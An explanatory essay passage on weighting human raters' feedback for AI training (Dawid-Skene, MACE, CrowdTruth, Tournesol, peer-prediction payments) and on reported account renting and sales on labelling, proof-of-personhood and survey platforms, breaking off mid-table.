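Someone has to write test questions and settle their answers, and raters who compare notes can learn to recognize the questions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) describe a method that doesn't need test questions because it estimates the true answers and the observers' error rates together. They developed it for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may never become available.

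It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true class. Here is one for a rater who leans towards A:

| | Rater says A | Rater says B |
|---|---|---|
| A is correct | 95% | 5% |
| B is correct | 40% | 60% |

If a rater votes A on 95% of items where A is correct and on 40% of items where B is correct, their vote for A is weak evidence, with a weight of log(0.95/0.40) = 0.86. Their vote for B has a weight of log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48, because they rarely vote B when A is correct.

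The platform knows neither the true labels nor the matrices, so it starts with a guess and alternates between two calculations. It fills in every matrix by counting, using its current estimate of the labels, and then uses the matrices to work out the probable labels again.

1. **Starting guess.** For each item *j*, set the probability *q*(*j*, *l*) that the true label is *l* to the share of raters who chose *l*.
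2. **Maximization step.** For each rater, add up *q*(*j*, *l*) over the items to which the rater gave label *c*, and divide by the sum of *q*(*j*, *l*) over all items the rater labelled. The result is the estimated chance that this rater says *c* when the truth is *l*. Also estimate how common each true label is.
3. **Expectation step.** For each item and each possible label *l*, multiply the frequency of *l* by every rater's estimated chance of giving the answer they gave if *l* were true. Rescale the products so that they sum to one. These are the new values of *q*(*j*, *l*).
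4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before. The process can still settle on a solution that is the best among similar ones but not the best overall, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM*. They compute a better starting guess by dividing the raters into three groups and comparing the groups' average answers. Their guarantee requires each group to give the correct label more often, on average, than any particular wrong one.

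A simpler version has just one accuracy *p* per rater. If there are two equally common labels, the expectation step then becomes the weighted vote described above:

log(*q*(A) / *q*(B)) = sum of w over raters who said A − sum of w over raters who said B

With test questions, *p* measures agreement with known answers, but here it measures agreement with the model's current guess, which the raters themselves produced.

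Dawid-Skene is a single-truth model, which assumes that each item has one correct label and treats disagreement as error. This makes sense for a medical record. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to preference data, with a third label for ties. It assumes that every comparison has a hidden true preference, but describes this as a statistical device, not a claim that only one answer is right.

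### How a 30% view disappears

Suppose ten careful raters judge 200 pairs of responses. They all agree on 100 pairs, choosing A in half and B in half. The other 100 pairs raise a question of taste, such as whether a joke about religion is acceptable. On all of these, seven raters choose A and three choose B, and nobody has made a mistake.

With one accuracy per rater, the model proceeds as follows.

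| Stage | Accuracy of the seven | Accuracy of the three | Probability that A is correct on a contested pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | | | 0.70 |
| Round 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.99997 |
| Round 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The three raters match the model's guess on the 100 agreed pairs and disagree with it on the other 100, so their accuracy is 0.5 and their weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. If the developer had counted votes equally, the Bradley-Terry gap in favour of A would have been log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With the weights, the votes that still count all favour A, and the gap grows until something else in the training stops it.

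The three also lose their influence on all other questions, so if they are pharmacists and the same batch includes questions about medication doses, their answers to those get no weight either. With 140 contested pairs and 60 agreed ones, their accuracy would drop to 0.3 and their weight to −0.85, so every vote they cast for B would count as evidence for A.

Some methods include such reversals on purpose. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a trust value for each rater. Training can make this value negative, which is meant to recover useful information from saboteurs. In synthetic tests, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when most raters were reliable. But the data fit equally well if every reward and every trust value changes sign, so when most raters are hostile,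 the method can mistake saboteurs for reliable raters and vice versa. It also cannot distinguish a saboteur from an honest rater whose tastes are opposite to the majority's.

The full confusion matrix gives the three raters slightly more weight. They choose B on all 50 pairs where B is the agreed answer and on 100 of the 150 where the model labels A correct. A vote for B from one of them therefore has a weight of log(1/0.67) = 0.41, and the seven still outvote them easily.

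### MACE and CrowdTruth

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) replaces the confusion matrix with a simple model of spamming. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced it for work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the model, each rater has a competence score θ, the probability that they try on a given item. When they try, they always give the true label. Otherwise they spam, picking a label according to fixed personal habits, such as always clicking the first option, regardless of the item. MACE estimates θ, the habits and the true labels by the same kind of alternation as Dawid-Skene.

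The three dissenters fit this description of a spammer because their answers match those of someone who tries on a third of the items and clicks B on the rest. The best-fitting θ is therefore one third. The model allows no other explanation for a careful rater who keeps disagreeing.

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied answers. One task asked whether one sentence follows from another, a question that usually has a correct answer. When they fitted the model with prior assumptions about raters, its competence scores correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with raters' accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raters' average agreement with others. The labels improved less, with accuracy rising from 90% under majority voting to 93% under MACE on the sentence task, and from 93% to 94% on a task about the order of events. Both methods scored 99% on the third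 task.

Hovy and colleagues also object to filtering raters by agreement. Removing the rater who agrees least with the others always raises the average agreement, even if that rater did the best work. There is no natural stopping point, and a developer who kept removing raters to raise agreement would end up with only one.

CrowdTruth is designed to preserve disagreement. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) scores raters, items and answer options together, to keep poor raters from making clear items look ambiguous and to avoid penalizing good raters when an item is ambiguous. A rater's quality is the product of two averages, one for agreement with other individual raters and one for agreement with the group's combined answer. Clear items, meaning those on which good raters agree, count for more in both averages. All scores start at one, and the program recalculates them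 until they stop changing.

These formulas give seven of the ten raters a quality of about 0.88 each and the three who chose B about 0.47 each. Because those three now count for less, B's share on the contested pairs falls from 30% to about 18.5%. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested MACE and CrowdTruth on real spam and found that both often remove dissenters instead of spam raters.

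### How four copies outrank five honest raters

Agreement is also easy to manufacture. For example, nine accounts might answer questions that each have two possible answers. Five belong to independent, honest raters who are each right 70% of the time. One operator runs the other four and always gives the same answer from all of them, chosen without regard to the truth.

Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. An honest rater and a copy agree half the time, and two copies always agree. The average agreement of each account with the other eight is therefore

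honest rater: (4 × 0.58 + 4 × 0.50) / 8 = 0.54

copy: (3 × 1.00 + 5 × 0.50) / 8 = 0.69

A platform that ranked accounts by agreement would put the four copies at the top. If it paid a bonus to the top four, the operator would collect all of it.

Dawid-Skene does no better. Starting from the vote shares, the one-accuracy version estimates an accuracy of 0.72 for the copies and 0.59 for the honest raters after the first round. The estimates move to 0.97 and 0.52 in the next round, then approach 1 and 0.5. The honest raters end up with a weight of zero, as the dissenters did, and the model outputs the operator's answers, which are right half the time. Weighting makes the data worse in this case, because an unweighted majority of all nine accounts would have been right 58% of the time. A majority of the five honest raters would have been right 84% of the time.

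If the operator could have only one account, its average agreement would be 0.50 and it would drop to last place, behind the honest raters at 0.56 each. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if raters reach their answers independently, and a uniqueness check removes one common reason they might not.

Proof of personhood cannot prevent different people from giving correlated ratings. Four friends may agree in a group chat always to choose the longer response, or four strangers may each ask the same chatbot. In both cases, their ratings statistically resemble those of one person with four accounts. If the chatbot systematically prefers long or flattering answers, the weighting will amplify that preference.

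### Tournesol and trust by vouching

A system can instead weight raters by who trusts them, without looking at their answers. Tournesol does this for its volunteers, who say which of two YouTube videos should be recommended more widely. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Tournesol* that they wanted proof of personhood for every account but that no reliable and scalable solution existed.

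Hoang and colleagues settled for using email addresses to decide which Tournesol users to trust. Tournesol trusts a user whose address is at a domain where one person would struggle to create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's, but not one with an ordinary Gmail address. Hoang and colleagues admitted that this does not rule out fake accounts and that it excludes most potential contributors, so trusted users can vouch for others.

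*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the current system, which has run on the site since September 2023 and turns vouches and comparisons into a score for each video.

**Trust.** A user with a trusted email address starts with a trust of 1, and everyone else starts with 0. Vouches then spread trust through the network:

trust of a user = the starting value + 0.8 × the sum, over everyone who vouches for the user, of (voucher's trust) / (5 + number of people the voucher vouches for)

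The maximum trust a user can have is 1. If a fully trusted user vouches for only one person, that person receives 0.8/6 = 0.13. If the same user vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, each receives less than 0.001, and together they receive just under 0.8. The fake accounts can pass this trust among themselves, but it shrinks by at least a fifth at each step. Hoang and colleagues prove that a fully trusted user's vouches can add at most 4 units of trust to the system in total, however many fake accounts the user creates. Douceur's rule of three vouchers has no such limit.

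**Voting rights.** Hoang and colleagues wanted people without trusted contacts to have some influence, so each video has a small budget of influence beyond what trust alone would justify. The budget is 2 units plus 10% of the trust of those who rated the video. If 50 fully trusted users and 100 users with no trust rate a video publicly, the budget is 7 units, and each untrusted user gets a vote worth 0.07. With 10,000 untrusted users, each vote is worth 0.0007, but together they still have 7 of the 57 units, or 12%. If a video has only five fully trusted raters, the budget is 2.5 units out of 7.5, or a third, so an attacker would gain most by targeting obscure videos. Flooding a video with fake accounts also takes influence from honest newcomers, who draw on the same budget.

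The system fits a version of the Bradley-Terry model to each user's comparisons, which gives every user a personal score for each video. It adjusts for differences in how widely users spread their scores, then combines them. At this stage, one unit of voting rights can move the combined score by at most 0.1, or about 10 points on the published scale from −100 to 100. The setting also favours videos that most people consider good over videos that half love and half detest. A 30% minority therefore keeps real influence, even if it is hostile.

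In the evaluation, simulated trustworthy users had broadly similar tastes, while untrustworthy ones had the opposite taste and vouched for one another. When each user's influence was tightly limited, the computed scores correlated positively with the true ones even if most users were untrustworthy. A looser limit gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy. The simulation assumed that everyone with a trusted email address was honest, so it did not test what happens when an attacker recruits one of them.

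By 2024, more than 10,000 active users had contributed over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. Several users thought the new system interpreted their input better, but Hoang and colleagues did not collect feedback systematically. The deployment shows that the method works at this scale, but it does not measure the method's accuracy because nobody knows the true score of a real video.

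The design would be hard to copy on a paid labelling platform, because volunteers have little reason to vouch for a stranger, but a vouch is worth money when people are paid by the task. Trust also starts from institutional email addresses, so university staff and their acquaintances are likely to have the most influence. That may be fine for judging science videos, but it would be a poor way to find out what the public considers offensive.

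### Paying raters to be honest

Payment for each answer can also encourage honesty. Peer prediction is a family of rules that pay raters according to how their answers compare with other people's, so that honest answers earn the most even when nobody can check the truth. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives an example.

Alice has hired a plumber and has to report whether the work was good. She knows that good plumbers satisfy 90% of their clients and bad ones 15%, and at first she thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is good. If he does good work, she will expect an 87% chance that another client is satisfied. If he does bad work, this drops to 39%. The website compares her report with one other client's and pays her $1.54 if both are positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ.

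| What Alice saw | Expected pay for a positive report | Expected pay for a negative report |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

If the other client is honest, Alice earns a dollar more by reporting honestly than by lying, whether the work she saw was good or bad. Negative reports are rarer, so they pay more. Otherwise, Alice would be tempted to report good work whatever she saw.

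To set these payments, the website's operator has to know what Alice believes. The payments are also vulnerable to clients who coordinate their reports. If all of them always report bad work, each earns $2.62 per report, while honest clients average about $1.40. Jurca and Faltings reduce the problem by comparing each report with at least four others and paying most when all but one of them match, since even a good plumber sometimes does a job that disappoints a client. Honest reports can then earn more than uniform ones. But they note that no payment rule can resist collusion when one party controls all the accounts.

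Under Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each rater gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The platform does not need to know anyone's beliefs. The rule rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted. If 40% of raters choose B when the typical prediction was 25%, each rater who chose B scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for the answer, while each who chose A scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. This encourages honesty because people tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so they expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted.

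The theory assumes many raters who start from the same beliefs and update them rationally. An operator can distort the result by using some accounts to choose B and others to predict that B will be rare, though the false predictions are penalized. The method also requires a prediction with every comparison, which doubles the work.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a payment rule designed for comparisons. A rater's preference for response A over response B suggests that a third response, C, is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The platform finds one person who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. It pays the rater 2 points if the rater and the first person both chose the first-named response or both chose the second-named one, and deducts 2 points if the rater and the second person match in the same way. If all three always choose the first-named response,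 the payment and the deduction cancel and the rater earns nothing.

Chen and colleagues prove that raters earn at least as much when they all report honestly as in any other stable arrangement where they all use the same strategy, though they earn exactly as much if they all reverse every answer. The proof assumes that the responses look equally promising in advance and that preferences are fairly consistent, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more reliably. On real data about sushi and music preferences, which only partly fitted these assumptions, honest reporting still earned more than the misreporting they tested.

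The proof covers only strategies based on the rater's own judgment of quality, and raters can earn more by ignoring quality and using another feature they can all see, such as length. If everyone chooses the longer response, their answers are perfectly consistent, and each earns an average of 0.67 points per comparison. Honest raters whose choices match the true order of quality 70% of the time earn about 0.11, because their mistakes prevent many of the matches. If everyone asked the same chatbot instead, the effect would be much the same.

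An experiment on Mechanical Turk suggests that raters would find such opportunities. In 2014, Gao and colleagues had participants play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and showed them what each outcome would pay. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the participants soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. They were truthful more often when their pay did not depend on their answers, as *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) also reports. Repeated play makes coordination easier, but full-time raters also repeat the same kind of task many times a day.

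Most of these guarantees also concern average pay. A rater who must reach a score threshold to keep the job may care more about avoiding a bad week. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without strong assumptions, no existing rule naturally guarantees honesty from everyone who simply prefers a higher score. The paper offers a rule that does so when there are two possible answers.

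### Approval rates and the value of a name

The simplest measure of a rater's reliability is the share of their past work that buyers accepted. On Mechanical Turk, a buyer can approve or reject each submission and restrict a task to workers above a chosen approval rate, commonly 95%.

Approval rates tend to drift upwards because rejecting work takes time, deprives the rater of pay and may start an argument, while approving it takes one click. The market also approves work automatically if the buyer does nothing for long enough. Suppose one rater does 2% of tasks badly and another does 20% badly, but buyers reject only one bad submission in ten. The approval rates are 99.8% and 98%, so both raters pass a 95% threshold and the gap between them shrinks from 18 percentage points to 1.8. Buyers may respond by raising the threshold to 99%, but this makes each rejection more damaging to honest raters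 and gives buyers another reason to avoid rejecting anyone.

A long record also lets a rater cheat for some time without consequences. After 1,000 approved tasks, a rater can submit 52 more that buyers reject and still stay above a 95% approval threshold. If buyers catch only one bad submission in ten, the rater can submit 1,000 bad tasks before reaching the threshold. The rater might also work carefully on low-paying tasks and carelessly on high-paying ones. A platform can limit this by counting only recent tasks, weighting each by its value and continuing to test established raters. But a shorter record is noisier, so an honest rater may lose access to work after one unlucky week.

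All these records are useful only if raters cannot easily discard them. Suppose a platform pays $0.20 per task until a rater has completed 500, and $1 after that. If new accounts are free, a banned rater can start again and lose $400 in pay over the first 500 tasks. An operator can also prepare several accounts in advance and switch to the next one after each ban. If each person can have only one account for life, a ban costs the rater all future earnings on the platform.

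The pseudonym from a personhood credential is enough to track a rater's reliability, but it lasts only as long as the secret number behind it. If a rater loses the phone that stores the number and the issuer provides a new credential, the rater starts again with no record, even if they had earned a good one or been banned. The expiry dates that Adler and colleagues recommend would cause the same problem at every renewal, unless the new credential preserved the old pseudonyms.

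A persistent pseudonym also makes a good record more valuable, since nobody can quickly build another. The platform ties the record to the account and gives the same weight to whoever logs in, so a rater who no longer wants the work can sell or rent out an account that has years of careful judgments on it.

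## Reports of sold accounts and borrowed identities on labelling platforms

People buy, sell and rent accounts on labelling platforms, including platforms that check workers' identities before they can start. Most of the public evidence concerns Outlier, owned by the labelling company Scale AI, whose clients have included OpenAI, Google and Meta. Journalists gathered this evidence by posing as customers, reading Scale's internal documents and interviewing workers.

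### Two undercover tests

To join Outlier, a rater enters a name and address, confirms a phone number, supplies ID and tax details, and sets up a payment method. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook groups where people offered accounts that had supposedly passed these steps, for Outlier and other companies such as CrowdGen and Prolific.

In the first test, the reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members as "Bartolome", who had Spanish residency, a Spanish phone number and an ID. A man with a Kenyan number, "Felix", asked to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Felix made his connection appear to come from Spain and entered Bartolome's number, and the confirmation message arrived on Bartolome's phone. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they did not learn whether it would have accepted the application. But the ID would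 have been genuine, and Bartolome could have taken any selfie himself. A check at enrolment can detect little in such a case, because someone else takes over the account only afterwards.

Bartolome also tried to buy a finished account. A seller called "Rehan" took $70, then another $30, and then asked for $50 more. Bartolome refused and never got the account. The reporters had shown that people take money for verified accounts, but not that this seller had one. Some sellers in this market may be defrauding buyers.

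For the second test, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian, and advertised in a Facebook group for someone to work on an Outlier account for 40% of its earnings. Six people from Kenya expressed interest. "Victor", who offered mathematics, chemistry and biology, showed Tudor a Canadian account. He said he had used it the week before and that its owner gave him 50%. "Jonathan", a mathematical problem-solver in Nairobi, sent images from an Italian account that showed dates and project names. "Mugo" offered a team but had no accounts left for them, because Outlier had blocked 40 accounts.

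These people were looking for work and had reason to exaggerate their experience. Mugo's complaint is more credible because it did not help him get hired. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning many more people and investigating the Facebook groups.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly. A spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that the company also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection, investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

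### Why an account in a rich country is worth renting

Outlier pays raters according to what is customary in their country. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, describes a rater in Britain who started at $15 an hour and one in India who earned at most $2 an hour. The rater in India earned $20 to $30 for about 15 hours of comparing pairs of AI answers, but received none of it because Outlier suspended the account.

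The British rater also did 12 hours of unpaid training for 36 hours of paid work, which lowered the average to about $11.25 an hour. If someone else had done all 48 hours for a 40% share, that person would have earned $4.50 an hour, still more than twice the Indian rate, and the account holder would have received the other $6.75. The figures are only illustrative because they come from two individuals on different projects, but both parties would still be better off even if the amounts were very different.

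Splitting the pay also suits a market with many swindlers, because a rater who works for a share risks only the most recent pay, while a buyer has to trust the seller with the whole price in advance, as Bartolome found out. Work on Outlier is irregular, and a share falls to nothing when there are no tasks, as in the week when Victor talked to Tudor. Someone planning the kind of attack costed earlier would need little money to start, because renting replaces the price of an account with a share of future wages.

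The shortage of tasks gives raters another reason to want several accounts. A rater in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that some people stay up all night to grab tasks as soon as they appear. LinkedIn's limit on how many messages each member can send has a similar effect. Indicator found more than half a dozen companies that get round it by sending clients' messages through rented profiles.

Blocking a country can also create demand for rented accounts. Remotasks, another Scale platform, shut down in Kenya in March 2024, leaving many people there who knew how to do the work. AlgorithmWatch suggests this is one reason so many of the people who answered its advertisement were Kenyan.

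Some people share accounts without being part of a criminal business. Families sometimes take turns working on one account, and food couriers lend theirs to friends who have no legal right to work.

### What renting does to the labels

Jonathan works on an Italian account held by a real person, who may have no other account. This violates the third of the six properties, that the account holder did the work. Other arrangements violate different properties and damage different parts of the data.

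| Who does the work | What fails | Country label | Expertise label | The judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician in Nairobi on an Italian account | The holder did the work | Wrong | May be right | May be good |
| One person on five rented accounts | The same, and in effect one account per person | Wrong for accounts from other countries | Right only by luck | One opinion counted five times |
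| A holder without the degree a project requires | Competence, probably | Right | Wrong | Doubtful |
| A qualified holder who submits a chatbot's choices | The judgment is the rater's own | Right | Right, but irrelevant | AI feedback |

The mathematician's false address does no harm when the task is to check a proof. Skilled people working under false details are probably common. AFP reports that the sociologist Antonio Casilli found data labellers to be mostly young people in low-wage countries who earn little for their level of education. A platform that removes every rented account will therefore lose some good raters. Victor thought that Outlier suspended accounts mainly for poor work. If he is right, the rented accounts that survive are disproportionately those used by competent people.

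When feedback is meant to measure a community's views, a false location distorts the result even if the rater is careful. Suppose 70% of raters in Italy and 40% of raters in Kenya would prefer response A, and people in Kenya use a fifth of the accounts registered in Italy. The accounts registered in Italy will then choose A 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% of the time, and the measured difference between the countries will fall from 30 percentage points to 24. In general, the difference shrinks by the share of accounts that the other country's raters use, and collecting more comparisons does not correct this. A developer who knew that share could correct the average, but would still not know which individual labels to reassign to Kenya.

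A reliability weight also becomes inaccurate when an account changes hands. If a rater who is right 90% of the time builds up an account's record and then rents the account to someone who is right 60% of the time, the platform will give the new person's judgments more than five times their proper weight until enough new test questions reveal the change.

### Scale's records and the missing denominator

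Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups offering access to real and fake AI-training accounts, according to the extracts in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged the problem. Scale's internal documents showed that the company had struggled for years with fraudulent accounts, duplicates and people disguising their location, and that, to reduce cheating, it had barred users in some countries from projects.

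TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 Scale project documents that anyone with the link could open. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Someone who took over another person's account could have used such a manual to learn what a trained rater was supposed to know.

Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes internal documents that Inc. obtained about "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme that was meant to have specialists train Google's AI systems. The documents, which cover March 2023 to April 2024, show that contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT, and that many were paid for it. Some contributors whom Scale caught disguised their location and came back. A former manager of the review queue said that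 clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them, and recalled receiving 800 spammers in one batch. Supervisors used an AI-text detector to vet submissions. Scale also told staff to turn away or remove contributors from several countries, including Kenya and Egypt, which would have excluded honest raters there too.

In the Bulba Experts case, identity verification would have made it harder to return after a ban, but it would not have fixed the missing degrees or the ChatGPT reasoning. The case is mainly evidence of missing expertise checks and overwhelmed reviewers, and is little evidence of how well a strictly verified pool performs.

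These investigations cannot show how common account renting is. The 100 Facebook groups may advertise the same accounts many times, and some of the accounts do not exist. Felix claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. That would be 3,650 a year on a platform that, according to its general manager, had tens of thousands of paid contributors over a year. Felix's claim is hard to believe, but there is no better figure.

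A platform could estimate how often someone other than the account holder is working by choosing active accounts at random and checking without warning who is at the keyboard. If it were somebody else in 25 of 500 checks, the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 7%. The checks would still miss cases where the holder sits nearby and steps in when a check appears.

Harm to models is even harder to establish. Scale disputes Inc.'s account and says it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. Landymore wonders whether some of the gibberish ended up in Google's models and contributed to errors in its AI search summaries, but offers no evidence of a connection. Finding one would require tracing particular labels from the platform into a training set, then retraining the model without them. The result would also depend on the kind of bad label, since random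 gibberish partly averages out but the preferences of a chatbot used by many workers do not.

### Checks after enrolment

Platforms can also keep checking accounts while people work. Outlier seems to have become stricter, judging by events in Nigeria. In *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, Ukoh (2026) describes how people there had quietly worked around the company's country restrictions for months. TikTok creators then published guides to doing so, with screenshots of their earnings, and thousands of new accounts followed. Outlier responded with strict checks of government ID and location, which locked out experienced raters as well as newcomers because both were working from a country it had not approved.

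Continuous identity checks also require platforms to monitor workers continuously. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under the EU's data protection law on 27 October 2026 over Outlier's tracking of workers and its biometric identity checks. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing. If they restricted such monitoring, it would be harder to police European accounts, which are among those people most want to rent.

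### Sold and rented proofs of personhood

Proof-of-personhood networks have a simpler version of the same problem. They do not hire raters, but their members often receive money just for being verified. In 2023 the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that merchants in Cambodia were offering iris scans for World, then called Worldcoin, at less than $30 each. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* notes that BlockBeats did not establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked for registration. Worldcoin denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of World ID fraud. More than 1.7 million people had signed up by then, according to The Block, so the detected cases amounted to less than 0.1% of users, a figure that excludes any undetected fraud.

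Police in Singapore later found evidence of a more organized trade. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024) describes recruiters who allegedly got people to sign up for Worldcoin, then took over their accounts and tokens in exchange for cash. The police arrested five people for suspected unlicensed payment services and seized more than 200 mobile phones, but did not say how many accounts had been transferred. A month later they had seven people under investigation, as The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024) reports. A crypto investigator has since accused World of having created a black market in verified accounts, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

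A network can make such sales unattractive, but renting may then take their place. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) documents this in Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give each person one vote and one share of the rewards. Every one to three weeks, members proved they were human by solving six picture puzzles in two minutes. Everyone did this at the same time, so one person could manage two or three accounts at most. Bots failed the puzzles throughout the period studied.

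Idena discouraged sales by locking a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw this money, but doing so cancelled the account's verified status. A seller could keep a copy of the key and empty the account right after the sale, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Operators found it easier to pay people to keep proving they were human. In December 2020, an operator in Russia admitted to having more than 500 participants, whom he paid in local currency. Some operators distributed altered software that hid the secret keys from the people taking the test. An account's median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes of effort, or $56 an hour. Ohlhaver and colleagues put median wages at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another large operator worked. An operator could therefore pay participants well above the local wage and keep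 most of the reward.

By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts, an average of roughly 260 each, although each account had a different, real person behind it. These entities also controlled the distribution of about 48% of Idena's rewards. Three of them held 19% of all accounts, and the largest held nearly 10%. By the formula given earlier for an operator who always votes one way, 10% of the accounts is enough to reverse a 55 to 45 majority among honest voters.

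Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred control from blockchain records. In all 31 of the largest pools of accounts, they found signs that an outsider held the keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once or sending all their earnings to one address. But the same pattern could come from people who knowingly hired someone to manage their accounts. They consider this unlikely because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from dissatisfied customers, and because operators with about 14% of the accounts confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. The case for outside access is strong. The conclusion that the participants did not understand what they had given up is less certain. (Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, though neither would obviously gain from publishing these results.)

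The account trade on labelling platforms runs in the opposite direction from Idena's, where people in poorer countries supplied the proof of personhood and better-informed operators controlled the accounts. On Outlier, people in richer countries supply the proof and people in poorer ones do the work. In both cases, an account passes from someone who can easily verify it to someone who can earn more with it. Labelling also takes hours of skilled effort, while Idena's test took two minutes, so the person doing the work has more bargaining power and may contribute their own judgment.

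Repeated face checks would make a bought account useless to the buyer, whose face wouldn't match. They are much less effective against renting, because the account holder gets a share of the pay and is willing to take the checks. Checking at unpredictable times would at least force the holder to stay available, which is inconvenient when the renter is in a different time zone and works during the holder's night.

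In March 2021 Idena began allowing pools to operate openly. Members could assign their accounts to a pool, which received all their rewards but had only one vote. By May 2022 people with independent accounts held 27% of the accounts and 89% of the votes. A labelling platform could also count all the accounts run by one broker as a single opinion. That would be fair if the broker dictated the answers, but it would waste the work of a team like Mugo's if each member judged independently. It would also depend on brokers declaring their accounts. Idena's operators declared their pools because they wanted the rewards and needed only one computer connected to the network instead of one per account, but an operator who wanted to influence a model would have no reason to do so.

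## Measurements of bots and AI-written answers on survey platforms

Nobody knows how many labelling accounts are rented. But survey researchers, who sometimes recruit on the same platforms as AI researchers, have tried for years to count the answers that don't come from an attentive person.

### From location fraud to chatbots

In the summer of 2018, researchers who ran surveys on Mechanical Turk began receiving nonsensical answers, and many suspected bots. Much of the bad data came from people outside the United States who hid their location to take surveys reserved for Americans. At the peak, about a fifth of respondents in some of these surveys connected from abroad or through servers that disguised their location.

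Some researchers continued to blame bots for bad survey data. In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* explains that critics replied that Webb and Tangney had counted unfinished questionnaires and treated failed attention checks as evidence of bots. An attention check is a question with a prescribed answer, such as an instruction to choose "disagree", and bored people often fail it.

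*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the bad data in four studies to fraudulent users outside the United States. When the researchers showed pictures of objects such as an eggplant to respondents with a poor record, 96% used the Indian English name ("brinjal") instead of the American one. The researchers also invited people whose answers looked automated to video interviews, and real people appeared on screen. One of the researchers, Leib Litman, found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale. Litman has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded CloudResearch, which sells access to screened participants, but the interviews are still strong evidence that people were behind the answers that looked automated.

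Proof of personhood would have let most of these people through, as long as each had only one account. Identity verification would have caught those who registered with their own documents, but not those who bought an American's account.

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West used keystroke data and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a summarization task used a language model. Language models are good at summarizing, so the share may be lower for other kinds of work.

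### The same survey on two platforms

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a more ordinary task, a survey about drones and privacy with both multiple-choice and open questions. In July and August 2025, they surveyed 250 people in the United States, 150 from Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 100 from Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval rates above 98%.

A script on the survey page recorded copying and pasting. The researchers flagged anyone who copied survey text and also pasted in a passage of at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged people who pasted text at least once per open question, or who admitted at the end that they had used AI. The last version of the survey blocked copying and pasting, so the researchers had to judge those responses from the other evidence.

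| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
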